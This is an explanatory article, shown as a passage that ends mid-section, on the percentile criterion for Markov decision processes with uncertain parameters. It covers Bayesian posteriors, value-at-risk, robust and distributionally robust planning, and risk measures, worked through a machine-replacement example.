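# The percentile criterion in reinforcement learning: planning when transition and reward estimates may be wrong

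## Planning with a model estimated from data

The percentile criterion is an objective for sequential decision problems in which the planner's model comes from limited data and may be wrong. The planner sets a probability, such as 95%, and looks for the policy that will reach the highest return with that probability. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor first presented the criterion in a 2007 conference paper. Delage and Mannor (2010) begin *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* by pointing out that people usually estimate the parameters of their decision models from data, so the strategy they pick often performs quite differently than they expected.

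The percentile criterion belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent learns to act over many steps. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) divides the field's methods into model-free ones, which learn a way of acting directly, and model-based ones, which first build a model of the environment from data and then optimize against it. Everything below concerns model-based methods, where one can ask how wrong the model might be.

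### A machine that wears out

The standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Suppose a workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn at the start of each week. A good machine earns 10 that week and is worn by the start of the next with probability $p$. A worn machine earns 2 a week and stays worn until the owner replaces it. Replacement costs 20, uses up the week, and leaves a good machine for the following week. The only real decision is whether to replace a worn machine. John Rust modelled a similar problem, the replacement of bus engines, as a dynamic program in 1987. *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in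 maintenance* (Shahri Majarshin, 2025) treats replacement as an MDP with uncertain parameters.

A policy assigns an action to every state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards under one fixed model, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ weeks away the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which the example uses throughout, a reward ten weeks off counts for about 35% of its face value. The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state under policy $\pi$ through the values of its possible successors:

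$$v(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v(s').$$

To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the planner takes the maximum over actions on the right-hand side and repeats the update until the values converge.

For the machine one can do this on paper. Under the policy "replace when worn", the two equations are $v(\text{good}) = 10 + 0.9[(1-p)\,v(\text{good}) + p\,v(\text{worn})]$ and $v(\text{worn}) = -20 + 0.9\,v(\text{good})$. Under "never replace", a worn machine is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. Solving for the value of starting with a good machine gives

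$$v_{\text{replace}} = \frac{10 - 18p}{0.1\,(1 + 0.9p)}, \qquad v_{\text{never}} = \frac{10 + 18p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

| Weekly wear probability $p$ | Replace when worn | Never replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| 0.2 | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| 0.3 | 36.2 | 41.6 |

The policies have equal value at $p = 25/99$, a little over 0.25. When $p$ is higher, a new machine gives too few good weeks to cover its price.

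### From counts to a posterior

The owner does not know $p$. Suppose the logbook covers 20 weeks that began with a good machine, and the machine wore out in 4 of them. The obvious estimate of $p$ is the relative frequency, $4/20 = 0.2$. In general, the estimated probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under an action is the number of observed transitions from $i$ to $j$ under that action, divided by the number of times the action was taken in $i$. Plug-in planning treats the estimate as the true probability, so the owner replaces worn machines and expects a return of 54.2.

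A Bayesian planner keeps a probability distribution over $p$. The usual choice for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which assigns to a vector of probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_m)$ a density proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. The parameters $\alpha_k$ act like imaginary earlier observations. This choice makes updating easy. If the data contain $N_k$ transitions to successor $k$, their likelihood is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{N_k}$. Multiplying this by the prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_k + N_k$. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) lists the properties a planner needs. Component $k$ has mean $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and variance $\alpha_k(\alpha_0 - \alpha_k)/(\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1))$. Any two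 components have negative covariance because the probabilities must sum to one.

A flat Dirichlet(1, 1) prior counts as one imaginary week for each outcome. Adding the logbook's 16 weeks of staying good and 4 of wearing out gives a Dirichlet(17, 5) posterior. The posterior mean of $p$ is $5/22 \approx 0.23$, and its standard deviation is about 0.09. The break-even point is well within one standard deviation of the mean, and the posterior probability that $p$ is above it, which would make "never replace" the better policy, is about 36%. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would cut the standard deviation to about 0.03.

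In a larger problem, the simplest approach is to give each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. This works poorly when there are more states than observations. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) consider hierarchical models more practical in that case, because these models use evidence about one state when estimating others.

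For rewards the convenient choice is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Suppose that the mean reward has a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the planner sees $N$ rewards with average $\bar{x}$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior is then normal too, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + N\bar{x}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + N/\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + N/\sigma^2}.$$

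So the posterior mean is an average of the prior guess and the data, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If the owner's prior for the weekly earnings of a good machine has mean 8 and variance 5, weekly noise has variance 25, and the 20 logged weeks average 10.5, then the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The posterior has mean 10 and variance 1. (In practice the noise variance is unknown as well, and planners often substitute the sample variance.)

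### How estimation errors reach the return

Behzadian and colleagues point out that MDPs are especially sensitive to errors in their parameters because the errors accumulate from step to step. In the workshop, an estimated weekly wear probability of 0.2 gives a new machine an 11% chance of still being good after ten weeks. If the true probability is 0.1, the chance is 35%, so a twofold error in the weekly probability becomes a more than threefold error over ten weeks. The best action can change along with the value, as it does in the workshop between $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$. Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) cite this sensitivity of the optimal policy as a reason to plan with several models at once.

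Errors in transitions and errors in rewards work differently. In matrix form, the values of all states under a fixed policy are

$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r,$$

with $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities and $r$ the vector of expected rewards. The vector $r$ enters linearly. If $P$ were known exactly, unbiased errors in the rewards would make the estimated value noisy but right on average. $P$ enters through a matrix inverse, so an estimate of $P$ that is right on average can still yield a value that is wrong on average. The table shows this on a small scale: for "never replace", the returns at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$ average 51.9, more than the 48.6 at the midpoint. The inverse also magnifies errors most when $\gamma$ is close to one, because then the distant future carries real weight.

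In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) measured the size of these effects using records from a mail-order clothing company, which chose at each mailing date which customers to send a catalogue. The records covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. They sorted customers into 64 states by the recency, frequency and monetary value of their purchases, and treated the model fitted to the full data set as the true model. They then split the customers into 250 groups of about 657,000 observations each, estimated a separate model from each group, and computed the value of the company's existing mailing policy under each model, with a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period.

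The true value, averaged over states, was \$28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged \$28.65, so the bias was negligible, but their standard deviation was \$0.97, and the 95% interval ran from \$26.59 to \$30.49, a width of about 14% of the true value. Each state had about 10,000 observations, and the average error in the transition probabilities was less than 0.001. In a second set of runs with larger groups, raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.996 increased the bias from 0.42% to 2.38% of the value and the standard deviation from 3.33% to 5.26%. In the accompanying theory, variance dominates because the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as data accumulate, while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations of the least-sampled state-action pair that the policy uses.

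The discussion so far concerns a policy fixed in advance. Choosing the policy with the best estimated return adds a further bias, which Mannor and colleagues isolate with a deliberately trivial example. There is one state and two actions, both with a true mean reward of zero, and the planner has $n$ samples of each. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the planner takes the larger of the two, which is positive on average. (For independent normal estimates with variance $1/n$, its mean is about $0.56/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.11 with 25 samples.) Optimizing over many policies produces the same bias on a larger scale, because it favors actions whose values are overestimated.

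In the catalogue data this bias was larger than the one from nonlinearity. The team computed the best policy from 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and then estimated its value again on the remaining data. The estimate from the 1% sample was higher by an average of 6.3% of the true optimal value of \$33.59, or about \$2 per customer. With 20% of the data the overestimate was still 1.6%, and the chosen policy was worth 0.9% less than the true best policy.

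These figures come from one company, and the team sampled single observations rather than whole customer histories so that the data would satisfy the Markov assumption. If anything, the figures probably make the plug-in approach look better than it usually is, because few planners have thousands of observations for each state. Holding back part of the data to value the finished policy removes the optimistic bias from the reported value, but it does not improve the policy, which the planner has already chosen because of errors in the estimates. Mannor and colleagues doubt that any general procedure can undo that loss. A planner can, however, take the uncertainty into account when choosing a policy.

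### Chance in the process and uncertainty about the model

Even if the owner knew that $p$ is exactly 0.2, one machine might wear out in its first week and another in its twentieth. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, so keeping more records doesn't reduce it. Not knowing whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.3 is epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model's parameters and shrinks as the owner collects more data.

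Mannor and colleagues call the resulting variances internal and parametric, and distinguish them with two experiments. The first fixes the model and simulates many histories from the same starting state, and the spread in outcomes is the internal variance. The second estimates the model many times from fresh data, and the spread in the average outcome under each estimate is the parametric variance. The distinction matters in practice because only the internal variance averages out. For an owner with a thousand machines, the luck of any one machine has little effect on the total, but all thousand share the same $p$, and if it is 0.3 instead of 0.2 they all do worse than expected. The catalogue company was in the same position with its customers. Someone holding a single financial portfolio has no such group to average over, and so has reason to care about both variances.

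The return, as defined above, is an expectation over the randomness of the process, so a fixed policy has a single return under a known model. When the model is uncertain, the posterior over models induces a probability distribution over the policy's return. All of the spread in that distribution is epistemic, meaning that it comes from uncertainty about the model.

### Fixed data

Most work on the percentile criterion assumes a batch, or offline, setting, in which the planner computes a policy from existing data and deploys it without collecting more. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) places this setting in high-stakes domains where exploration is infeasible or too expensive. Behzadian and colleagues give medicine and robotics as examples. Work in this area also commonly assumes that the rewards are known and only the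 transitions are uncertain.

Planning from fixed data removes the need to divide effort between trying new actions and exploiting those that already look good, a problem that occupies much of reinforcement learning. But an agent that keeps learning will try an overrated action, see the poor results and correct its estimate, whereas with fixed data the mistake stays in the policy for as long as the policy is in use. Rarely tried actions are the main danger, and Mannor and colleagues warned in their 2004 paper that they may look better than they are. A planner therefore has good reason to want, before deployment, a figure that the return is unlikely to fall below. If that figure is too low, Behzadian and colleagues note, the people responsible can still collect more data or choose another method.

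A quantile is such a figure. Informally, the $\delta$-quantile of a random quantity $X$ is the level that $X$ falls below with probability $\delta$. Lobo and colleagues define it as the largest $t$ for which $\Pr[X \ge t] \ge 1 - \delta$, which also covers distributions with jumps. The median is the 0.5-quantile. The percentile criterion ranks policies by a low quantile of their return. For the workshop, the posterior Dirichlet(17, 5) gives a 10% probability that $p$ exceeds about 0.345. The return of "replace when worn" falls as $p$ rises, so its 0.1-quantile is the return at that value of $p$. This is about 29, compared with the plug-in estimate of 54.2.

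## The percentile objective between trust and worst case

In the workshop, the return of "never replace" also falls as $p$ rises, so its 0.1-quantile is again the return at $p \approx 0.345$, about 39.5. This is well above the 29 for "replace when worn". Given the same logbook, an owner who wants 90% certainty should therefore keep a worn machine running, while one who trusts the estimate of 0.2 should replace it.

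### The formal objective

Let $\rho(\pi, P)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$, and let $\tilde{P}$ stand for the uncertain model, distributed according to the posterior. In the formulation of Behzadian and colleagues, the percentile criterion is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \max_{y}\; \left\{\, y \;:\; \Pr\left[\rho(\pi, \tilde{P}) \ge y\right] \ge 1 - \delta \,\right\}.$$

The planner fixes the failure probability $\delta$ in advance, and the optimization yields a policy and a promised level $y$. The failure probability reflects uncertainty about which model is true, not chance within the process. The model stays the same at every step, so the true wear probability, whatever it is, applies every week. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) call such transition probabilities static in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*,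 as opposed to ones that vary at random from period to period.

The objective is the same as maximizing a quantile. Hold the policy fixed and raise $y$. The probability of reaching $y$ can only fall or stay the same, so the levels that satisfy the constraint run from minus infinity up to some greatest level. By the definition of a quantile given earlier, that greatest level is the $\delta$-quantile of the return, or its value-at-risk (VaR). The inner maximization therefore computes a VaR, and the whole problem becomes

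$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathrm{VaR}_\delta\left[\rho(\pi, \tilde{P})\right].$$

The name VaR comes from finance. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that people there typically apply it to the randomness of outcomes, not to uncertainty about a model's parameters. Conventions for the level differ. Benyamine and colleagues define $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ as the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, so their $\alpha = 0.95$ corresponds to $\delta = 0.05$ here.

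Within the Bayesian model, a planner who knows the quantiles exactly can pick the policy with the highest one without the optimistic bias that affects plug-in planning. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, uses the established name for this bias, the "optimizer's curse". Given the data, every policy has a posterior probability of at most $\delta$ of falling short of its own $\delta$-quantile, and this includes the chosen policy. The bias returns if the planner estimates the quantiles from a small number of posterior samples and then picks the policy with the highest estimate.

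### Origins in chance-constrained programming

The condition inside the braces is a chance constraint, a requirement that only has to hold with a stated probability. Chance constraints are much older than their use in reinforcement learning. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented them as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty and gave an industrial example. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, looked for conditions under which such a problem has a deterministic equivalent, an ordinary optimization problem with no random elements.

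The workshop problem has a simple deterministic equivalent. Because the return of either policy falls as $p$ rises, "at least $y$ with 90% probability" means the same as "at least $y$ when $p = 0.345$", so the owner only has to compare the two policies' returns at that value. This works because there is only one unknown and it affects both policies in the same direction. With hundreds of unknown probabilities, a change that lowers one policy's return may raise another's.

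Delage and Mannor brought chance constraints to MDPs with uncertain parameters. Their 2007 paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, described the percentile criterion as capturing the trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the uncertainty. Their 2010 article covers percentile criteria under several forms of uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and lists "value at risk" and "chance-constrained optimization" among its keywords. The problem can be solved efficiently under some of these forms but is highly intractable under others.

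### What changes as δ changes

An example with a single uncertain step, using data from Russel and Petrik's poster *Beyond Confidence Regions*, shows how the promised level depends on $\delta$. The process moves from a starting state to one of three successors, worth 10, 5 and −1. The planner has seen 11 transitions: 4 to the first successor, 6 to the second and 1 to the third. There is no immediate reward or discounting, so the starting state's value is the average of the successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities.

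The plug-in value is $(4 \cdot 10 + 6 \cdot 5 - 1)/11 \approx 6.27$. A uniform prior adds one imaginary transition to each successor, which gives a Dirichlet(5, 7, 2) posterior and a posterior mean of $(5 \cdot 10 + 7 \cdot 5 - 2)/14 \approx 5.93$. The mean is lower because the imaginary transition doubles the bad successor's count but raises each of the other two by a quarter or less.

For the quantiles one needs the whole distribution of the value. A Dirichlet vector has the same distribution as independent gamma variables divided by their sum, and from this one can work out the posterior probability that the value is at most $t$. For $t$ between −1 and 5 it is

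$$F(t) = \left(\frac{t+1}{11}\right)^{5} \left(\frac{t+1}{6}\right)^{7} \left[1 + \frac{5(10-t)}{11} + \frac{7(5-t)}{6}\right].$$

Suppose the planner could instead choose an alternative known to be worth exactly 4.5. The formula gives $F(4.5) \approx 0.069$, so the uncertain action has a 6.9% posterior probability of being worth less than the alternative. The percentile criterion selects the uncertain action when $\delta$ is above 0.069 and the alternative when $\delta$ is below it.

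| Failure probability $\delta$ | Level of the uncertain action | Choice against a certain 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.96 | Uncertain action |
| 0.2 | 5.16 | Uncertain action |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | Known alternative |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | Known alternative |
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | Known alternative |
| 0 | −1 | Known alternative |

These levels are calculated directly from the posterior. The poster gives 5.8 as the 20% level, but under Dirichlet(5, 7, 2) the value has a 43% probability of being below 5.8. The poster also gives true transition probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a resulting value of 6.3, but the correct value is $3 + 2.5 - 0.2 = 5.3$. The plug-in figure is therefore too high by nearly one unit, whereas it would be almost exact if the true value were 6.3. The true value is above both the 20% and 5% levels. A planner who used $\delta = 0.05$ and took the alternative would have given up 0.8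 for safety.

At $\delta = 0.5$ the criterion maximizes the median return, which is close to the posterior mean here but may not be in a more skewed distribution. Behzadian and colleagues restrict $\delta$ to values below one half and describe higher values as risk-seeking. A planner with $\delta = 0.8$ would rank each policy by the return it has only a 20% chance of reaching. They write that people commonly choose a small positive value in practice, such as 0.05.

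At $\delta = 0$ the level has to hold under every model that the posterior does not rule out. Benyamine and colleagues express this through the essential infimum, the greatest lower bound that holds for a random quantity with probability one, and show that worst-case planning maximizes it. In the example the essential infimum is −1, the value if every transition led to the bad successor. A Dirichlet posterior with positive parameters never excludes any part of the range, so the worst case would still be −1 after a million good transitions. The table shows how little probability the worst models have, since allowing even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the level fails raises it to about 2. Worst-case planning on data therefore needs a smaller ambiguity set, and a planner who chooses one that contains the true model with 95% probability has in effect chosen a nonzero $\delta$.

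Plug-in planning does not correspond to any fixed $\delta$. Under the posterior above, the plug-in value of 6.27 has only a 37% chance of being reached or exceeded, but that percentage depends on the data and the prior, and the planner never chose it. Plug-in planning is negligent because it ignores the posterior's spread. With 1,100 observations in the same proportions, the plug-in value would still be 6.27, but the 5% level would rise from 4.3 to about 6.1. A planner who looks only at the plug-in value cannot tell how well the data support it.

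### What the promised level is for

The planner can use the level $y$ to rank policies and can also compare it with what the application requires. If a hospital needs a treatment policy to do at least as well as its current practice, and $y$ is above that result, the hospital has a reason to deploy the policy. If $y$ is below it, the hospital can still collect more data or try another method. Russel and Petrik also suggest mitigation strategies and training for people who will have to live with the policy.

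The level alone is not enough to decide which of these to do, but its distance from the posterior mean helps. In the three-successor example with $\delta = 0.05$, the level of 4.32 is below the alternative's 4.5, while the mean of 5.93 is well above it. The uncertain action looks good on average and fails the test mainly because there are only 11 observations. If another 11 came in with the same proportions, the posterior would be Dirichlet(9, 13, 3) and the level would rise to about 4.9, enough to change the decision. The new observations could also turn out worse, in which case the planner would have been right to wait. If the alternative were worth 7, more data would be unlikely to help, because the mean itself would be below the alternative.

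The level also lets the people who approve a policy decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable without having to follow the optimization. But $y$ doesn't show how badly the policy does under the remaining 5% of models. The conditional value-at-risk takes this into account by averaging over those models.

### How much depends on the prior

A posterior probability of 95% is only as reliable as the prior used to compute it. This is a serious objection to the percentile criterion because the prior matters most when data are scarce, and scarce data are the reason for using the criterion.

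In this example, the prior can change which action the planner chooses. A planner who adds no imaginary observations has a Dirichlet(4, 6, 1) posterior, whose mean equals the plug-in value of 6.27. Its 5% level is 4.67, so this planner prefers the uncertain action to the alternative worth 4.5. Under the uniform prior, the 5% level is 4.32, so the planner chooses the alternative. A third planner, who has some reason to worry about the bad successor, might start with two imaginary transitions to it instead of one. The posterior is then Dirichlet(5, 7, 3), and the 5% level drops to 3.80. All three planners have seen the same 11 transitions, but the highest and lowest of their 5% levels differ by 0.87. That is more than the 0.84 difference between the 20% and 5% levels under the uniform prior, so it makes little sense to debate whether $\delta$ should be 0.2 or 0.05 without examining the prior.

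With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, all three levels would be between 5.6 and 5.8. But in a large MDP, the data rarely grow evenly. If a state-action pair appears only twice in the log, its estimate remains sensitive to the prior, even if other pairs have thousands of observations. Hierarchical models help with such pairs only by assuming that states resemble one another, which is also part of the prior.

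One defence of using a prior is that it at least makes the assumptions explicit. A planner can try several priors, as above, and check whether the chosen policy stays the same. If it changes, the planner can either justify a particular prior from knowledge of the problem or look for a guarantee that requires weaker assumptions.

### Confidence sets in place of a prior

Frequentist statistics offers a guarantee without a prior by treating the true model as fixed and the data as random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses an observation history to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability $1-\beta$ chosen in advance, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

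The reason this yields a percentile guarantee takes one step, which Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets as an exercise. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the region, $P^0$ the true model, $\hat{\pi}$ the robust policy and $\hat{y}$ its worst-case return over $\mathcal{P}$. If $P^0$ lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the return of $\hat{\pi}$ under $P^0$ cannot be lower than its minimum over the whole region. The promised level can therefore fail only when the region misses the true model, so

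$$\Pr\left[\rho(\hat{\pi}, P^0) \ge \hat{y}\right] \;\ge\; \Pr\left[P^0 \in \mathcal{P}\right].$$

Here the policy, the level and the region are all random, since they depend on the data.

For the workshop, the classical 90% upper confidence limit for $p$ is the value at which 4 or fewer wear-outs in 20 weeks has a 10% probability. This limit is about 0.361, slightly higher than the Bayesian 0.345. Both policies do worst at this limit. "Never replace" is again better, and its promised level is 38.8, compared with 39.5 under the Bayesian approach. With one unknown probability and a flat prior, the two approaches therefore give nearly the same result.

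The Bayesian and frequentist approaches still support different claims. The Bayesian owner can say that, given this logbook, there is a 90% probability that the policy will reach its level. The frequentist owner can say only that the procedure produces a level that holds for at least 90% of the logbooks that could have been recorded, whatever the true $p$. The second claim may be more useful to a regulator who has to approve many policies and does not trust the applicants' priors. It is less useful to someone with one logbook and one machine who wants to know how likely this particular policy is to fall short of its level.

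Going without a prior also has a drawback where there are no data. If nobody has ever tried an action in some state, a confidence region that makes no further assumptions has to include every possible distribution over next states, and the worst case uses the least favorable one. A prior would add an assumption about these distributions, which may be wrong. But confidence regions also rely on a statistical model of how the data arose, so if the process is not Markov, or if it changes after deployment, the stated 90% can fail just as a Bayesian 90% can.

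### Probabilities that the planner knows only in part

A planner may know more than a set of plausible models but less than a full prior over them. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) distinguishes methods by how much they use of what is known about the parameters' distribution. Bayesian methods use complete information about it, which often makes the problem harder, while distributionally robust methods use incomplete information that ordinary robust MDPs leave out.

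Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use ideas from psychology to argue for a position between plug-in and robust planning. They see both as cases of neglect of probability, the tendency to disregard probabilities when deciding under uncertainty. Plug-in planning has a "normalcy bias", the attitude that a disaster that has never happened never will. Relative frequencies fit this description closely. If the planner in the example had not seen the one transition to the bad successor, that transition's estimated probability would be zero and the plug-in value would be 7. Robust planning has a "zero-risk bias", a preference for small certain benefits over uncertain ones, however large. The planner who rejects the uncertain action because it might be worth −1 has this bias, since no amount of favourable evidence could change the decision.

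In this formulation, the planner specifies a sequence of sets of parameter values, each containing the one before, and assigns a confidence level to each set. A probability distribution over the parameters is admissible if it is consistent with the confidence level of every set. The planner then maximizes the expected return under the worst admissible distribution.

Suppose the planner in the three-successor example will commit only to the following: the value of the uncertain action is at least 5.16 with 80% probability, at least 4.32 with 95% probability, and at least −1 for certain. The least favourable distribution puts as much probability as it can on low values. It therefore places 80% at 5.16, another 15% at 4.32 and the last 5% at −1, for an expected value of

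$$0.80 \cdot 5.16 + 0.15 \cdot 4.32 + 0.05 \cdot (-1) \approx 4.73.$$

This is above 4.5, so the planner takes the uncertain action. Without the 80% statement, the value would be $0.95 \cdot 4.32 - 0.05 \approx 4.05$, and the planner would choose the alternative. That statement changes the choice even though it is imprecise and the planner never specified a full prior. The worst case still counts, but only with the 5% weight the planner could not rule out.

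Xu and Mannor prove that this problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set, solvable in polynomial time under mild technical conditions. The nested structure is a limitation when the evidence supports two separate possibilities. If the workshop's machine came from one of two suppliers, with wear probabilities near 0.1 and near 0.4, nested intervals could cover both values only by including everything between them. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) requires only that any two sets be either nested or disjoint, which allows separate sets around each peak of such a distribution.

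This is an attractive reply to the objection about priors, because planners often know a few confidence regions but rarely know a whole distribution. However, it changes the objective. The figure of 4.73 is a pessimistic average, so the planner cannot tell stakeholders that the return will reach it with 95% probability. Anyone who needs a return that holds with a given probability has to take the worst return within one of the nested sets, which is 4.32 for the 95% set.

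## Risk aversion about the model, not about luck

A planner who uses the percentile criterion guards against a wrong model and not against bad luck, so an individual machine may still earn much less than the 39.5 promised for "never replace". Much of the literature on risk in MDPs takes the opposite position, and Benyamine and colleagues contrast the two objectives:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \phi\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\big|\, \pi, \tilde{P}\,\big]\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \phi\Big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \ \text{ with } P \text{ known.}$$

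Here $\phi$ is a risk measure, a rule that turns a random quantity into a single number, such as its mean or a quantile. On the left, the inner expectation averages out luck under each model, and $\phi$ applies to how that average varies from model to model. On the right, the planner knows $P$ and applies $\phi$ to the rewards collected in a single run.

Suppose the workshop's owner can buy a machine of either an old design or a new one. The old design has a long record. Half of its machines earn 80 over their lives and half earn 20, and nobody can tell in advance which a machine will earn. Machines of the new design all earn the same amount, but there is little data on how much. The owner assigns 90% probability to a model in which each earns 60 and 10% to a model in which each earns 30.

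| 5% level of | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings, model uncertain | 50 | 30 |
| One machine's earnings, most likely model taken as known | 20 | 60 |
| One machine's earnings, both uncertainties together | 20 | 30 |

The percentile criterion uses the top row and selects the old design, which has expected earnings of 50 whatever is true of the new one. A planner who trusts the most likely model and worries only about luck uses the middle row and selects the new design.

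### When luck averages out

The right choice depends on how many machines the owner buys, because only the internal variance averages out. The average earnings of $n$ machines have variance $900/n$ for the old design and 81 for the new one for any $n$, so the new design has the larger variance from 12 machines on. With a thousand machines, the 5% level of the average is about 48 for the old design and still 30 for the new one.

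Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use this argument to justify neutrality to luck. They consider it especially suitable when the objective is a sum over many instances of a problem, such as the total inventory cost of many types of supplies.

The argument assumes that instances share the same model errors but have independent luck. If a planner estimates the demand for each item separately and the errors are independent, the errors also partly cancel, and there is less reason to worry about the model. In the relief operations that Meraklı and Küçükyavuz study, a war or famine could plausibly raise demand for many items at once, so shared errors are a concern. Luck doesn't average out if the same event affects every instance, such as a flood that hits every warehouse in a region.

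A single long run also averages out some of the luck. If weekly rewards are independent, the ratio of standard deviation to mean for their discounted sum is $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)}$ times the ratio for a single week. This factor is 0.23 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.07 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Neutrality to luck is harder to defend for a decision that someone makes only once. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, give investing for retirement and skydiving as examples. They also plan air travel using on-time records of US flights from February 2011. Between Shreveport and a Puerto Rican airport, one plan has an expected travel time of 12 hours 21 minutes but an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. Another takes less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability. A traveller with an important meeting may prefer the second plan,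 even with no doubts about the delay probabilities used to evaluate both. The percentile criterion does not reflect this preference, because with a known model it picks the policy with the highest expected return.

### Percentiles of luck

The name "percentile" also appears in work on risk that comes from chance rather than from errors in the model. In 1995, Filar, Krass and Ross asked whether some policy in a known MDP achieves a given long-run average reward with a given probability. The average reward is random even in a known MDP because the process may settle into one of several closed groups of states, depending on chance.

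Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, fix a target and maximize the probability that the total reward reaches it. In one example, the first step yields +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields +1 or −2 with equal probability. If the agent makes the same choice whatever the first reward was, the total is at least 0 with probability 0.5. Taking the sure 0 after +1 and gambling after −1 raises this probability to 0.75. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so this policy lowers the expected total from 0 to −0.25, and a planner who knows the model and is neutral to luck would never gamble.

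In this example, the best action depends on the reward collected so far. When the model is uncertain, the past can matter for a different reason, because earlier transitions are evidence about which model is true. Xu and Mannor distinguish their problem from the one Delage and Mannor study, and note that techniques for that problem do not apply to their own.

Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, also maximize a quantile of the realized reward, and they apply the method to the timing of HIV treatment. For example, a physician might want to maximize the health improvement that a patient will reach with at least 90% probability. Their dynamic program computes the best value for every quantile in a single pass. Applying it to an estimated model would produce a policy that guards against bad luck but not against errors in the estimate.

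### One formula for several attitudes

Benyamine and colleagues call the left-hand objective an ambiguity-averse MDP. Different choices of $\phi$ give models that researchers had introduced separately. The table applies five of these models to the workshop's Dirichlet(17, 5) posterior, with $\delta = 0.1$ and an entropic parameter $\beta = 0.1$.

| Risk measure $\phi$ | Replace when worn | Never replace |
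|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Entropic risk | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Value-at-risk | 28.9 | 39.5 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 21.3 | 37.6 |
| Worst case | −42.1 | 28.0 |

The posterior mean return is neutral towards model uncertainty, and it is the only one of the five that favours replacement. It averages the returns under all the models, whereas plug-in planning takes the return under an average model. At the posterior mean of $p$, "replace when worn" is worth 49.1, about 1 less than its mean return.

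The worst case in the workshop is a machine that always wears out within a week. VaR counts how much probability lies below a level and disregards how far below it the returns fall. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages the returns in the worst $\delta$ share of models. In the notation used here, Benyamine and colleagues compute it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta[X] = \sup_{\xi}\; \Big\{\, \xi - \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\xi - X,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

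The best $\xi$ is the VaR, so CVaR equals VaR minus a penalty for the average shortfall below the VaR. The penalty is 7.6 for "replace when worn" and 1.9 for "never replace". CVaR approaches the posterior mean as $\delta$ approaches 1 and the worst case as $\delta$ approaches 0.

The entropic risk measure takes every model into account but gives exponentially more weight to the bad ones:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta[X] = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

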